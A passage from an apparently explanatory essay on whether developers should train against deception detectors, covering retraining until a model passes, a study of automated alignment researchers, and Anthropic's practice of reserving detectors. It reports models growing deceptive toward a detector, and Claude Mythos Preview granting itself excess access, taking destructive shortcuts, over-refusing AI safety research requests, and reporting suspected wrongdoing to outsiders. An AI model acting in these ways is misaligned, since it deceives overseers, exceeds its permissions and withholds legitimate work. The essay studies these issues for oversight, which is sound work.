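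So neither policy is always better. The reply's case is strongest early in training, when a model may be too weak to fool the detector. OpenAI's coding experiment fits this, since the penalized model at first wrote more genuine solutions and became deceptive later. But a developer who trains against the only detector can't tell when the model becomes deceptive.

Rejecting models is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need five or six complete training runs on average. According to the reply, a company would probably not discard many runs if each cost $10 billion.

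Using several detectors could make each run more informative. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being aligned, and passing either of two detectors multiplies the odds by nine. If the detectors' errors are independent, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. But independence is hard to achieve. In the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues, judges not used in training lost accuracy along with the judge that was.

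### Retraining until something passes

A developer who rejects one model after another is also searching for a model that passes. How much this weakens the test depends on how the developer responds to the failures.

In the mildest case, the developer tries training ideas from a list in random order and stops when a model passes the test. The results affect only when the developer stops, so 20 attempts allow at most 20 possible final models. With 10,000 test examples, the bound on overfitting is then 1.8 points, which means the search hardly overfits the examples.

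But failures are still evidence about the remaining ideas, which may share the same flaws. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, with the same detector as before. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as in MacDermott's calculation. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 19%, because it is now more likely that no idea works and the eleventh model passed despite being misaligned.

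A developer who retries until a model passes, ignoring the number of failures, ends up with an aligned model 35% of the time. Counting the failures and setting a limit in advance would keep the developer from mistaking a pass that came from repeated retries for evidence of alignment.

Real developers also let failures guide what they try next. MacDermott thinks this is still much closer to random sampling than to training directly on the score. He notes that overfitting to a validation set, the data used to choose between models, is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. The Kaggle results support him on ordinary prediction tasks, for which the contest organisers had fresh, correctly labelled data to compare against. For misconduct, developers would need an independent check on behaviour, which they often lack.

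Chen, Wen and Kirchner recently used this kind of search to improve model behaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents trained small models, saw their scores on three to five safety benchmarks per problem, and tried again for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test examples, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

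For all ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. With several benchmarks, real improvement was apparently easier to find than a trick that worked on all of them.

Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for some later tests, which made it part of the search. They therefore kept a separate behavioural audit for the end and selected nothing on its results. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' best benchmark score is too high, because it is the maximum of about 150 noisy results. The experiment covers problems that public benchmarks can already measure, so it gives less reason for confidence about misconduct that nobody can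 yet detect.

### A developer that keeps detectors in reserve

Anthropic describes a similar division in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It treats its monitoring of training, its alignment audits and its monitoring of deployed models as a "test set", and says it doesn't train directly against any of them. When one reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simpler test that reproduces it and use that to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from both.

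Findings still influence training. During early internal use, for example, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training environments that penalized such behaviour, but made them different from its evaluations and did not adjust them to improve evaluation results. These environments gave no reward for finishing the task, so a model gained nothing in them by misbehaving more discreetly.

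Anthropic also tries to find the cause of a subtle problem before fixing it. When a model refused too many requests about AI safety research, staff traced the refusals to an imbalance in other training data and corrected the imbalance, without training on safety research requests. They left some problems unfixed, including a tendency to report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because they had not studied the causes closely enough.

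Anthropic acknowledges that frequent rounds of testing and fixing can cause overfitting even without direct training on a test, and judges the risk for Mythos Preview to be low. By the counting argument, outsiders could better assess that judgment if they knew how many findings led to changes and how much detail each finding contained, since a written description of a failure can carry far more information than a pass or fail. Keeping the tests out of training also depends on the training code working as intended, and the error that exposed the model's reasoning to reward code had already broken another of the company's rules about what to keep out of training.
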